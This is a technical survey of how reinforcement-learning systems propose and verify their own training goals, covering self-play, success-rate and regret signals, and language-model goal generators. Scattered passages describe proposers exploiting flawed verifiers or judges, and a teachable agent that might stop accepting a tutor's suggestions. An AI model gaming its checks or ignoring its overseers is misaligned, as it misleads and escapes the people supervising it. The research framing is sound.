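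To illustrate this, Florensa and colleagues built an artificial Bob that could return from anywhere within a certain radius. After ten rounds of training, Alice had settled on stopping in a small area just outside that circle. When the researchers enlarged the circle, all her stopping points fell inside it and earned no reward, and she never found the new edge.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied in a footnote that Held and colleagues' analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's ability that is unlikely in practice. That is a fair criticism of the artificial example, because some of Alice's stops would probably still have landed outside the circle if it had grown slowly. But it doesn't explain the maze result, where Bob was an ordinary learner and Alice still got stuck.

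The maze result may not apply to every version of the method, though. In their own continuous tasks, Sukhbaatar and colleagues divided each movement into five to nine options, each with its own probability, so opposite directions could both stay likely. Florensa and colleagues were also testing self-play as a competitor to their own method.

### How much the practice helped

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried self-play in five environments, with ten runs of each experiment:

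| Environment | Target task | Result with self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway with 25 positions | Go to a given position and stop | About as good as a visit-count bonus |
| Maze with a light switch and a door | Reach a flag behind the door | Much faster than training on the target task alone |
| Car in a valley | Build up enough momentum to escape | About as good as two leading exploration methods |
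| Swimming worm | Eat green apples and avoid red bombs | Earlier rewards than those two methods, similar final score |
| StarCraft, a strategy game | Build as many marines as possible in 200 steps | Faster than a visit-count bonus, with a higher final score |

In the hallway, an Alice who acted at random helped a little at first, but she rarely got far from where she started, so Bob never practised long trips. In the maze, the random Alice never used more than one object in a round. The trained Alice started by touching nothing, then moved on to tasks with one, two and finally three objects.

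These comparisons count only the steps spent on the target task, not those spent on self-play. This makes sense if extrinsic reward is hard to obtain, for example because a person has to provide it, but less sense if running the environment is the main constraint. Self-play made up only 1% of training for the car, but in one version of the worm experiment it took 75% of the steps. Counting every step would quadruple the total for that version.

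The maze experiments also showed how much the benefit depends on what Bob practises. In the target task the light is always off, so the agent must first turn it on. Sukhbaatar and colleagues varied how often the light was off at the start of a self-play round. When it was off only 30% of the time, the reverse version worked well and the repeat version did poorly. Because the light was usually on, Alice's tasks tended to involve turning it off. Bob then practised turning it back on in the reverse version, as the target task requires, but practised turning it off in the repeat version.

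Alice's reward doesn't depend on the target task, so she can't correct such a mismatch. The researchers have to notice it and change the starting conditions or the version of the game.

### Learning from Alice's own solution

The 2017 experiments used self-play to supplement training on a target task. *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, OpenAI, 2021) trained Bob by self-play alone. A simulated robot arm had to move objects on a table into a goal arrangement. Bob succeeded if every object was within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its goal position and orientation. The researchers then tested Bob on hand-designed tasks left out of training.

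Each episode was a game of up to five goals:

1. Alice and Bob get identical copies of a table with objects on it.
2. Alice moves things around for a fixed number of steps (100 in the experiments with blocks). The resulting arrangement is the goal. If nothing has moved, or something has fallen off the table, the goal is invalid and the episode ends.
3. Bob tries to produce the same arrangement from the same starting position.
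4. Alice sets the next goal. If Bob has failed, he gets no more turns in that episode and his remaining turns count as failures, but Alice carries on.

Bob earns 1 point for each object he puts in place, loses it if he moves the object away again, and gets 5 more when the whole arrangement is right. Alice's reward for each goal depends on whether all the objects are inside an area that the arm can reach and the camera can see:

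| Alice's goal | Bob succeeds | Bob fails |
|---|---|---|
| All objects inside the area | 1 | 6 |
| Some object outside the area | −2 | 3 |

Alice gets no reward for an invalid goal. The 3-point penalty discourages goals outside the area but doesn't rule them out, because she still scores more for an outside goal that Bob fails to reach than for an inside goal that he reaches.

Alice's speed no longer affects her reward, so she has no direct incentive to look for simple tasks. She gets the maximum reward whenever Bob fails, so he could easily have ended up with only failures to learn from. Plappert and colleagues address this by using the fact that Alice has already solved every goal she sets.

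Whenever Bob fails, the system turns Alice's actions into a demonstration for him. It labels each of her steps with the final arrangement, as if she had been aiming for it all along. Bob then learns by behavioural cloning, which makes a policy more likely to choose the actions in a demonstration. His training minimises

L = L_RL + 0.5 · L_ABC

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and L_ABC is the loss for "Alice behavioural cloning". As *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) points out, Bob can then learn something even from a failed attempt.

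Alice might have reached an arrangement by accident or by a roundabout route, so Bob ignored her demonstrations of goals he could already reach. The researchers also limited how fast Bob could change by making cloning stop raising an action's probability once it was 20% above its value at data collection (0.12 instead of 0.10, for example). Alice and Bob played against past versions of each other in 20% of games to keep training stable and prevent forgetting.

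### Results on tasks Bob had never practised

The smaller experiments used one or two blocks and tested Bob on pushing blocks into place, flipping them, holding one in the air and stacking them. Bob learned all four tasks without training on the tests themselves.

Plappert and colleagues compared him with policies that did train on those tasks. One that trained on the full mixture from the start learned nothing. Another started with goals close to the blocks' original positions, and the goals moved further away as it improved. It learned only to push and flip a single block. A third, which was given lifting and stacking goals more and more often, learned nothing either. Combining all these hand-made curricula still didn't produce a policy that could pick up or stack blocks. The team says it spent a decent amount of time trying to improve these alternatives, though someone else might have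 found a better curriculum.

The researchers also removed parts of their method one at a time:

| Change | Effect on the block tests |
|---|---|
| No learning from Alice's actions | Bob solved none of them |
| No limit on how fast cloning changes Bob | Slightly slower on lifting and stacking, and some instability |
| Demonstrations used even when Bob succeeded | Noticeable instability on flipping |
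| One goal per episode instead of five | Much slower and less stable |
| Alice's reward based on time, as in 2017 | Very similar performance |

The first row suggests that, in this setting, Bob needed both good goals and demonstrations of how to reach them. No person supplied those demonstrations, but the result should not be credited to goal-setting alone.

Alice showed little sign of getting stuck. In the experiments with two blocks, Plappert and colleagues paired versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training. Later Alices tended to set goals that a given Bob found harder, and later Bobs did better against a given Alice. Alice also found goals the researchers hadn't thought of, such as lifting several blocks at once, or building a tower and steadying it with a joint of the arm. Bob eventually learned to do these too. Like Sukhbaatar and colleagues, the team divided each movement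 into separate options (11 here), which avoids the single-peak problem from the maze.

A larger experiment used camera images and up to ten objects of many different shapes, with 256 graphics processors for each policy. The researchers then tested Bob on new objects, with tasks that included laying a table, standing dominoes in a curve and solving a tangram puzzle. Bob did reasonably well on many of the tests but had trouble trapping rolling balls, building a rainbow out of arched pieces and stacking more than three blocks in the right order. All of this took place in simulation.

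### What a demonstration guarantees

Bob can certainly reach any state Alice has reached if he starts from the same place, has as much time, and the same actions always have the same results. In the reverse version, where Bob must undo what Alice did, her success doesn't show that his task is possible, because she may have done something irreversible, such as breaking an egg. If outcomes are partly random, Alice may have reached the state by luck, and the same actions may fail for Bob.

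The drawback of this guarantee is that Alice can propose only what she can already reach. *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022) notes that her ability to explore and learn limits the goals she can set. AMIGo's teacher can choose a tile in a locked room before anyone has opened the door. To set the same goal, Alice would have to find the key and open the door herself, and she starts out acting more or less at random.

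This may be why asymmetric self-play scored zero on AMIGo's six locked-door tasks. The implementation that Campero and colleagues used did learn some easier tasks, so it wasn't broken. However, they didn't train Bob to clone Alice's actions, so their result doesn't show that the 2021 version of the method would also fail. Cloning would help Bob follow Alice through the door, but she would still have to get through it first.

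The repeat version also needs exact resets. A simulator can put every object back where it was, but a physical robot would need someone to do it between turns. Plappert and colleagues suggest training in simulation and then adapting Bob to a real robot.

Even a goal that Bob can certainly reach may be useless as practice. If Alice leaves the table untouched, Bob succeeds by doing nothing. If she pushes a block out of the camera's view, he can't see where it should go. Plappert and colleagues had to write rules against both.

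## How a proposer tells a useful goal from an easy or impossible one

AMIGo judges a goal by how many steps the student needs, and asymmetric self-play compares Bob's time with Alice's. Other systems use the solver's success rate, predictions of that rate, its recent improvement, or its regret (how far it falls short of the best possible result). These signals differ in how hard they are to compute, and each can lead the proposer to choose bad goals in a different way.

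### Success rates

The simplest rule is to keep the goals that the solver reaches only some of the time. Held and colleagues keep a goal g if

0.1 ≤ p(g) ≤ 0.9

where p(g) is the probability that the current solver reaches g within the time limit. Their system, GoalGAN, trains a classifier to recognise goals inside this band and a generator to produce goals that the classifier accepts.

Measuring p(g) is the most resource-intensive step. GoalGAN reuses the solver's training attempts, which gives at most about four per goal. With four attempts, the measured rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so in practice a goal passes if it has at least one success and one failure. A goal with a true success rate of 5% passes this test about 19% of the time, and a goal with a true rate of 50% fails it one time in eight.

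In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, only about 20% of the training goals were in the band between too easy and too hard. That was enough for the robot to learn faster than it did with random goals or asymmetric self-play. It learned almost as fast as with a method that drew goals at random and threw away every one outside the band, though that method needed orders of magnitude more attempts.

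Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, replace the band with a score they call learnability:

p(1 − p)

In the score p(1 − p), p is the agent's chance of a success it can learn from, and 1 − p is its room for improvement. The score is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and 0 at 0% or 100%. Some systems that train language models on problems the models write themselves use similar rewards.

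The method runs the solver on 5,000 random tasks, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores and draws half of its training tasks from those. With the default of 2,000 steps per task, each new selection takes 10 million steps, which is practical only in a very fast simulator.

Neither rule can distinguish an impossible goal from one that is just slightly too hard, because the success rate is zero for both.

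### Predicting success instead of measuring it

Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, train a third network, the judge, to predict whether the solver will reach a goal. The judge can learn from a single attempt at each goal because it generalises across similar ones. The proposer receives a random target success rate f and has to produce a goal that the judge rates at that level. Its penalty is

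(logit J(g) − logit f)²

where J(g) is the judge's predicted probability of success and logit x = ln(x / (1 − x)). If the target is 0.5 and the judge rates the goal at 0.8, the penalty is 1.92.

With this penalty alone, the proposer could keep producing the same few goals, or impossible goals that the judge has overrated. The training therefore also favours variety and goals like those the solver has reached, whether or not it was trying to. In one test, where the agent had to bring two given colours next to each other in the centre of its view, sometimes by carrying one object to another, removing any of these three training terms made the results substantially worse.

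GoalGAN did about as well as the method of Racanière and colleagues when goals were locations, but when goals were colours it tended to propose ones that were too easy. They suggest that its classifier mostly separated possible colours from impossible ones. Their own proposer had a similar difficulty in a grid world where the agent combines coloured objects and the possible results change every episode. It worked well at first, but with more objects and colours it could not reliably produce feasible goals.

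Another option is to use the solver's own predictions. Many reinforcement-learning systems train a network to predict the return from a given state, action and goal. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, train three such networks separately and favour goals on which they disagree. From a random batch of goals, the system picks g with probability

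δ(g) / Σ δ(g′)

where δ(g) is the standard deviation of the three predictions for g, and the sum runs over the batch.

Suppose the solver loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal, up to 50 steps:

| Goal | Three predicted returns | Standard deviation | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby | −4, −5, −4 | 0.5 | 4% |
| At the edge of the solver's ability | −15, −28, −40 | 10.2 | 92% |
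| Far out of reach | −49, −50, −50 | 0.5 | 4% |

This method needs extra networks but no extra attempts, and in a maze test ten networks did no better than three. It learned faster than the alternatives on most of 16 robot and maze tasks. It also beat GoalGAN on two tasks with a four-legged robot, but so did random goals. This was probably because both relabeled failed attempts with the goals those attempts reached, which GoalGAN did not do, so the comparison is little evidence about which signal is better.

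Disagreement is also an indirect measure of difficulty. Three networks can agree and all be wrong, or disagree only because they have seen little data. At the start of training their differences come from random initialisation, so the choice of goals is close to random.

### Learning progress

A solver that has to guess the result of a coin toss will succeed half the time, however long it practises. The goal gets the highest possible learnability score because the score peaks at a 50% success rate, even though the solver has nothing to learn from it. Baranes and Oudeyer's robots avoided such goals by favouring goals on which their performance was improving.

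Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define learning progress on a goal as the gain from k more episodes of practice on it:

p_{t+k}(g) − p_t(g)

where p_t(g) is the success rate after t episodes of training. Nobody can measure future success, so most systems assume that recent progress will continue and use

|p_t(g) − p_{t−k}(g)|

The absolute value means that goals the solver is forgetting also get more practice.

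Measuring learning progress requires two estimates of the solver's success rate, and errors in either can look like progress. If the solver makes four attempts before training and four after, and its true success rate stays at 50%, the two estimates will still differ by 27 percentage points on average. Held and colleagues tried choosing goals by learning progress instead of by their band of success rates. The four-legged robot learned about equally well, but measuring progress took more attempts.

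Testing the solver takes more computation as the number of goals grows. Retesting every goal is accurate but slow. Updating estimates only for goals the solver has just practised takes less computation, but misses improvement on other goals that use the same skills. Experts can group similar goals, but this assumes that practising one group doesn't improve performance on another, and it can hide differences within groups.

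MAGELLAN, a method for agents built on language models, learns these relationships instead. A copy of the agent's language model processes the goal, and a small network on top of it predicts the success rate. Both train on the results of recent episodes, so a success on one goal also changes the predictions for goals with similar meanings. The system keeps older versions of the predictor and estimates progress as the difference between the old and new predictions.

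Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text environment with a large set of goals. Their agent mastered all the goals, while earlier methods failed unless experts had grouped the goals for them. MAGELLAN did about as well as an estimator that was given those groups.

A goal that the solver has never reached shows no past progress, even if the solver is about to learn it. MAGELLAN therefore starts by picking goals at random and continues to do so at least 20% of the time.

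### Regret and the second solver

AMIGo's teacher loses reward for impossible goals. A proposer rewarded only when the solver does badly could wall off the exit of a maze.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, address this by adding a second solver, which they call the antagonist. Their system, PAIRED, has a proposer that builds whole mazes by placing the agent, the exit and up to 50 walls. Both solvers then attempt the maze. The proposer's reward is an estimate of the first solver's regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the return it gets:

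regret ≈ (second solver's best return) − (first solver's average return)

The second solver also earns reward for this gap, so it and the proposer are on the same side.

Consider two mazes with a limit of 250 steps and AMIGo's reward formula, which gives 0.82 for reaching the exit in 50 steps and 0.64 for reaching it in 100. Each solver makes four attempts:

| Maze | Second solver's returns | First solver's returns | Reward for a purely hostile proposer | Estimated regret |
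|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit walled off | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Exit reachable | 0.82, 0.64, 0, 0 | 0.64, 0, 0, 0 | −0.16 | 0.82 − 0.16 = 0.66 |

The hostile proposer gets a higher reward for the impossible maze, while PAIRED's proposer gets a higher reward for the possible one. PAIRED also favours simpler mazes among those that the first solver always fails. The proposer's reward is 0.82 if the second solver finishes such a maze in 50 steps, and 0.28 if it takes 200.

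Dennis and colleagues then tested the first solver on mazes that people had designed and that it had never seen:

| Training method | Success on "Labyrinth" | Success on "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Purely hostile proposer | 10% | 0% |
| Random mazes | 0% | 0% |

### What minimax regret guarantees

A minimax-regret policy keeps its largest regret on any task as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's first solver has such a policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the proposer and second solver could not do better even by changing their strategies together.

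Suppose a cautious policy scores 0 on each of two tasks, while a bold policy scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. The cautious policy has the better worst score, but its largest regret is 100, compared with 1 for the bold policy, so the bold policy is the better choice under minimax regret. More generally, if some policy succeeds on every task where success is possible, a minimax-regret policy will too, provided that the gap between success and failure scores is larger than the differences among success scores or among failure scores.

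Training may never reach this equilibrium, though. If it reaches an equilibrium where the proposer and second solver do not coordinate, the proof guarantees only that the first solver does at least as well as the second on every task, so the first may still perform badly if the second does.

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, found that PAIRED failed to learn when its proposer built websites instead of mazes. One reason they give is that both solvers had similar scores early on, so the regret was close to zero and the proposer had almost nothing to learn from. They changed the estimate to

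max(R_A, R_P) − ½(R_A + R_P)

where R_A and R_P are the two solvers' returns. This is half the absolute difference between them, so the proposer earns reward whichever solver is ahead.

The proposer still gets no reward if both solvers do equally badly. Gur and colleagues therefore also rewarded it for building simpler pages while the better solver was failing and more complex ones once that solver was succeeding. With this reward and the change to the regret estimate, agents completed more than 80% of the easiest test tasks. However, Dennis and colleagues had tried a similar change to the estimate in their mazes, and it did worse than the original estimate.

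Many later methods drop the second solver and estimate regret from the first solver's own results. One common estimate takes the best return the solver has ever had on a task and subtracts the return it now predicts. Rutherford and colleagues tested this estimate on 2,500 tasks in a simulator for robot navigation. It did not correlate with learnability and had a slight positive correlation with success rate, so it often selected tasks the solver had already mastered. They suspect the solver's predictions were poor because it could see only part of its surroundings.

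In all four test domains, training on tasks with high p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, outperformed the methods that estimate regret. But regret worked well where it could be computed exactly, which suggests that the estimates were the main problem.

### When the highest regret teaches nothing

Regret can lead to bad training even when it is computed exactly. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a T-shaped maze with a goal hidden in one of its two arms. The solver earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. It can't see which arm is correct, so it has to guess, and its average return is 0. A policy that happened to choose the correct arm in that maze would earn 1, so the regret is 1 and practice can't reduce it.

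If the proposer can also build ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9, regret on those mazes can't exceed 0.9 either, so a proposer that maximises regret will end up proposing only T-mazes. The solver may then never learn to solve an ordinary maze, but it still has a minimax-regret policy, because its largest regret would be 1 on the T-mazes anyway. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

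Their method, ReMiDi, trains in rounds:

1. Train a proposer and solver on regret as usual, for a fixed number of steps.
2. Keep the solver's behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise in the tasks chosen so far.
3. Start a new proposer that can't choose tasks the solver would be unable to tell apart from the earlier ones, and train again.

There is a proof that if every round reaches equilibrium, the solver keeps its minimax-regret guarantee, its regret on earlier tasks doesn't change, and its largest regret on the remaining tasks never increases.

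In one experiment, the solver had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The answer was sometimes visible, with a reward of 1 or −1, and sometimes hidden, with a reward of 10 or −10. Ordinary regret-based training selected almost only problems with hidden answers, and the solver did not learn to pull the correct lever even when the answer was visible. With ReMiDi, the solver always got the visible answers right. With either method, it did no better than chance on the hidden ones.

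The researchers designed these experiments to produce stagnation, which they say has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that practical estimates of regret are inaccurate, so a proposer is less likely to settle on the tasks with the highest true regret. Using ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations each set of tasks can produce, which may be impractical outside simple simulators.

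### The same goals under different signals

The table compares the signals on five kinds of goal, where success is worth 1 and failure 0. It assumes perfect measurements.

| Goal | Earlier and current success rate | In GoalGAN's band | p(1 − p) | Learning progress | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 1.0, 1.0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improving | 0.3, 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
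| Pure guess between two options | 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Possible but never reached | 0, 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Impossible | 0, 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only regret distinguishes the last two goals, but measuring it requires a solver that can already achieve the possible one. Of these signals, only learning progress distinguishes improvement from guessing. Held and colleagues avoid the guessing problem by assuming that some policy can reliably reach every reachable goal. This assumption is reasonable for moving a robot to a given spot, but it isn't true of the T-maze.

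### Whether anyone wants the task done

These signals all measure how much a solver could learn from a task, but not whether anyone wants the task done. Racanière and colleagues give the example of training a self-driving car to do flips, which would be difficult and novel but not very useful. A proposer using any signal in the table would favour more practice at flips while the car was still getting better at them.

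One proposed method is to give the proposer examples of the tasks people want and add a training term that pulls its goals towards them. This was tested with pairs of 12 bright colours that an untrained agent rarely produced. Training only on the wanted pairs taught the agent nothing. With the ordinary proposer, the agent eventually learned to produce them, and with the targeted one it learned much sooner.

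The advantage was smaller in the grid world with coloured objects, where the agent could already do some of the intended tasks early in training. Practising those tasks directly gave faster progress at first, but the agent reached its best performance sooner with the targeted proposer. In both cases, people had to supply the examples.

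## What a goal is made of and who checks it

Every proposer can propose only goals that its designers gave it a way to express, and training can use only those that a verifier can check. AMIGo's teacher, for example, has no way to propose selecting a wand.

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair:

g = (z_g, R_g)

Here z_g is a representation of the goal that the policy can take as input, and R_g is an achievement function that the verifier computes to measure progress towards the goal. In AMIGo, z_g is a tile's coordinates, and R_g checks whether the tile has changed. Most of the surveyed systems can choose only from a range of goals that engineers fixed in advance.

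R_g usually evaluates one state at a time, so it can't express a goal like "jump twice" unless someone adds a record of earlier events to the state.

### Coordinates, target states and images

A verifier for coordinates is rarely wrong about what happened, but it is crude. AMIGo's verifier, for example, doesn't distinguish walking onto an empty tile from dropping a ball there.

A target state can describe more, such as the positions of several blocks. The usual test is

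R_g(s) = 1 if D(φ(s), z_g) < ε, and 0 otherwise

where φ extracts the features of state s that matter, D is a distance and ε is the tolerance. OpenAI's robot arm used a test like this. A large tolerance passes near misses and a small one fails good attempts. Anything that φ leaves out has no effect on the reward, so a robot judged only on the position of its blocks can knock over a glass without penalty.

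Images can show almost any visible arrangement, but they are harder to compare. Suppose the goal is an 84 × 84 pixel image of a cup on a table, with brightness from 0 to 1. The cup covers 100 pixels and differs from the table by 0.5. If the cup is missing, the sum of squared differences from the goal is 100 × 0.5² = 25. If the cup is there but every pixel is brighter by 0.1, the sum is 7,056 × 0.1² ≈ 71, so the table without a cup counts as the better match.

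When a goal is an image, researchers usually train a network to compress images, then compare the compressed versions of the goal and the agent's current view. This helps only if the compression preserves the objects that matter to the goal. Others train a network to estimate how many steps separate two states. Proposers that learn to generate images from past experience tend to produce goals similar to what the agent has already seen.

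### Goals in words

Mu and colleagues replaced AMIGo's coordinates with sentences. Their version, L-AMIGo, needs an environment that describes events in words, as many games do. For example, when the agent opens a red door, the game outputs "open the red door". The teacher proposes goals from a list that starts empty and gains each new message the student triggers. The student earns intrinsic reward if the game outputs exactly the message the teacher proposed. The teacher's reward works as in AMIGo.

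Some messages are impossible on a given map, which may not have a red door. L-AMIGo's teacher therefore has two parts. A policy network learns which goals earn the teacher reward, and a grounding network estimates whether each goal is possible from the starting state. The teacher multiplies the two outputs and rescales the results to add up to 1. With made-up numbers for a map without a red door:

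| Goal | Policy network | Grounding network | Product | Chance of being proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the red door | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Open the door (any colour) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 75% |
| Pick up the key | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 22% |

The grounding network trains on the first message the student triggers in each episode. Its target is 1 for that message and 0 for the others on the list. These labels are rough, because a goal the student could have reached later also counts as 0. Without the grounding network, L-AMIGo did just as well in MiniHack but somewhat worse in MiniGrid, where door colours change between episodes.

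Mu and colleagues tested L-AMIGo on the six MiniGrid tasks described earlier and seven MiniHack tasks, with five runs of each. MiniGrid had 652 possible messages, of which a typical task required only 6 to 12. MiniHack's messages included many useless ones, such as "that is a silly thing to zap". The scores are interquartile means:

| Tasks | Coordinate goals (AMIGo) | Sentence goals (L-AMIGo) |
|---|---|---|
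| MiniGrid | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| MiniHack | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| All 13 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The overall gain is 47%, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. However, the MiniGrid agents couldn't read the game's messages as part of their observations. When both versions could read them, the MiniGrid agents scored 0.88 with coordinate goals and 0.90 with sentence goals, although L-AMIGo still learned faster or more reliably. The MiniHack result is better evidence for sentence goals because both versions could read the messages there.

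The researchers also replaced each sentence with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" and "go to the blue door" no longer had anything in common. With numbers, L-AMIGo scored about 0.64, which is 0.20 lower than with sentences and closer to its score with coordinates. The wording itself therefore seems to account for most of L-AMIGo's gain over coordinates. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the main benefit of language is that one sentence covers many states, which a number can also do.

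L-AMIGo can verify goals reliably by exact matching, because the game outputs only true messages. But exact matching treats "go to the door" and "approach the door" as different goals. The method also can't handle an unlimited number of messages, and Mu and colleagues limited MiniHack to 100 messages per environment.

### Asking a language model for goals

L-AMIGo has to learn from scratch which sentences are worth proposing. In the hard wand task, its teacher went through a phase of proposing to throw stones at the minotaur, which doesn't work. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used a language model that already had some common sense. Their method, ELLM, repeats these steps:

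1. A program describes in words what the agent sees and carries.
2. The language model suggests goals, and the system removes those the agent has already achieved in that episode.
3. The agent acts, and a captioner describes what it did.
4. Another network turns the caption and each goal into vectors. If a goal's vector is similar enough to the caption's, the agent earns a reward.

The loop is not adversarial, since the language model doesn't train and gets nothing for proposing hard goals.

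The main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Du and colleagues expanded its actions to 260, including nonsense like "drink furnace". Without extrinsic reward, the ELLM agent unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents with novelty bonuses unlocked fewer than three, and an agent rewarded for achieving goals from a correct list of sensible ones unlocked nine. The example goals in the prompt helped the language model considerably, because they included six of the ten sensible actions that earned the agent reward.

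About 16% of the language model's suggestions, such as "attack plant", went against common sense, but these made up 32% of the rewarded goals. The verifier counted an action as a success if the agent tried it in front of the right object, and attacking a plant is easy. Goals that the game's rules don't allow, such as building a house, never earned a reward.

These figures come from a captioner with direct access to the game's data. A second captioner, trained on 847 human captions and 900 synthetic ones, missed 11% of achievements on average. It missed "chop grass" every time, because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) instead of the action. Its errors also often led to rewards for things the agent hadn't done, especially when two achievements shared a word like "wood" or "stone". ELLM performed worse with this captioner but still explored fairly well.

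Gaps in the language model's suggestions can matter as much as errors in checking. The suggestions never included making a wood pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone.

### Judging which goals are interesting

ELLM doesn't measure how difficult a goal is for the agent. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) combines learning progress with a language model's estimate of what people would find interesting. The second signal is useful because an agent can make progress indefinitely on small variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI weights each task by learning progress, then multiplies the weight by 0.001 if the language model labels the task boring.

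In Crafter, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 repetitive ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 written tasks, and in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The table shows how many tasks the agent learned:

| Environment | Success rate that counts as learned | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 20% | 4 | 55 | 82 |
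| BabyAI | 20% | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 60% | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress alone. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and most people would agree that "collect seven wood" adds little to "collect six wood". The result doesn't show that a language model can judge less obvious cases.

In the kitchen experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the goals and the programs that checked them. Code can test for any combination or sequence of states that the simulator records, so the supply of goals was unlimited. The result is harder to interpret than those for the other two environments because each method was scored only on tasks it had sampled itself. The two comparison methods sampled tasks at random, and most of these were too difficult, so GPT-4 may have led partly because it chose easier tasks.

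A program can also run without errors but check the wrong thing. One of GPT-4's goals was to slice a potato with a knife. The program for that goal checked that the potato was visible, then that the knife was visible, and then that the potato was sliced, but it didn't check whether the agent had used the knife.

Zhang and colleagues expect the judge of what is interesting to have flaws too, and they warn that a proposer trained to satisfy it would eventually find them. They suggest updating the judge with human feedback. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the successor to OMNI, the language model writes the code for whole environments. A second check then compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones to judge whether it is still interesting. This check should catch repetition, but it relies on the same kind of judgement.

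### When the agent is its own verifier

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that agents built on language models can generate entire goals in ordinary language. Their implementation still limits what they can do, even if their behaviour looks unlimited. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave such agents no task or score. The researchers put 13 copies of an agent built on the coding assistant Claude Code on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents had six commands, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and their instructions described them as curious and easily bored. The island reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes.

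The agents built towers, spelled names in cubes, tried bowling and ran experiments on the island's physics. One set itself the goal of hopping around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground. The experienced agents generally did better than new ones when they were later tested on four measurable tasks, such as building a tall tower.

The simulator reported where everything was, but the agent itself judged whether it had reached its goal, with no separate program to check. It then recorded what it had learned in its notes. One agent noted as fact that the rock could not be placed, and later discovered that it could. Agents rarely deleted notes, so mistakes could persist. When Cloos and colleagues removed a false belief from an agent's notes, the agent performed better. Removing a useful technique made the agent worse at the task that needed it.

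### Agents that people can teach

Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that an agent that decided everything for itself would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose agents that choose their own goals but let a tutor influence which goals they can represent or which ones they select, much as parents guide a child's play.

IMAGINE, an earlier agent by Colas and colleagues, uses the first approach. A simulated tutor describes some of the things the agent does, such as "you grasped a red rose". Each description becomes a possible goal and an example from which the agent learns its own achievement function. The tutor can therefore shape the agent's goals by choosing what to describe. But IMAGINE also creates new goals by swapping words between known sentences, so it has to use its learned achievement function on goals for which the tutor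 never gave an example.

Help Me Explore uses the second approach to train an agent that arranges five blocks. The tutor suggests a configuration at the edge of what the agent knows, and if the agent succeeds, the tutor suggests another just beyond it. The agent remembers both and can practise them later. It learned best when the tutor set the goals for a moderate share of its episodes, and did worse with only its own goals or only the tutor's.

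This agent always pursues a suggested goal immediately. Sigaud and colleagues say a more realistic agent would weigh the tutor's goals against its own, and that some agents would then be more teachable than others. The researchers had no mechanism for this yet. Such an agent might be more like a child, but its tutor could no longer rely on it to accept suggestions.

### The goal space as a limit on the agent

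People can control a narrow goal space by reviewing every goal in it. Someone could read all 652 of MiniGrid's messages in an afternoon and delete any the agent should not pursue. This is impossible when a goal can be any sentence or program, so people have to rely on general rules or another model to filter the goals.

This control limits only which goals the agent can set. An agent that can only choose tiles as goals can still break things on its way to one. Limiting practice goals to a short list also doesn't determine what final objective the agent will have after training.

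More expressive goals generally require the verifier to interpret more, which makes the verifier easier to fool. Checking whether a tile has changed requires almost no interpretation, but deciding whether a caption matches a sentence requires a lot. L-AMIGo is a partial exception because the game itself produces the messages. Code execution and proof checkers can also serve as strict verifiers for some programming and mathematics problems.

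A verifier's mistakes also distort the difficulty signal. Suppose a goal is impossible, but the verifier wrongly passes 30% of attempts. The measured success rate is then 0.3, and the goal's learnability score, p(1 − p), is 0.21, close to the maximum. A proposer rewarded for learnability would be rewarded for continuing to propose it.

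## Language models that write and solve their own problems

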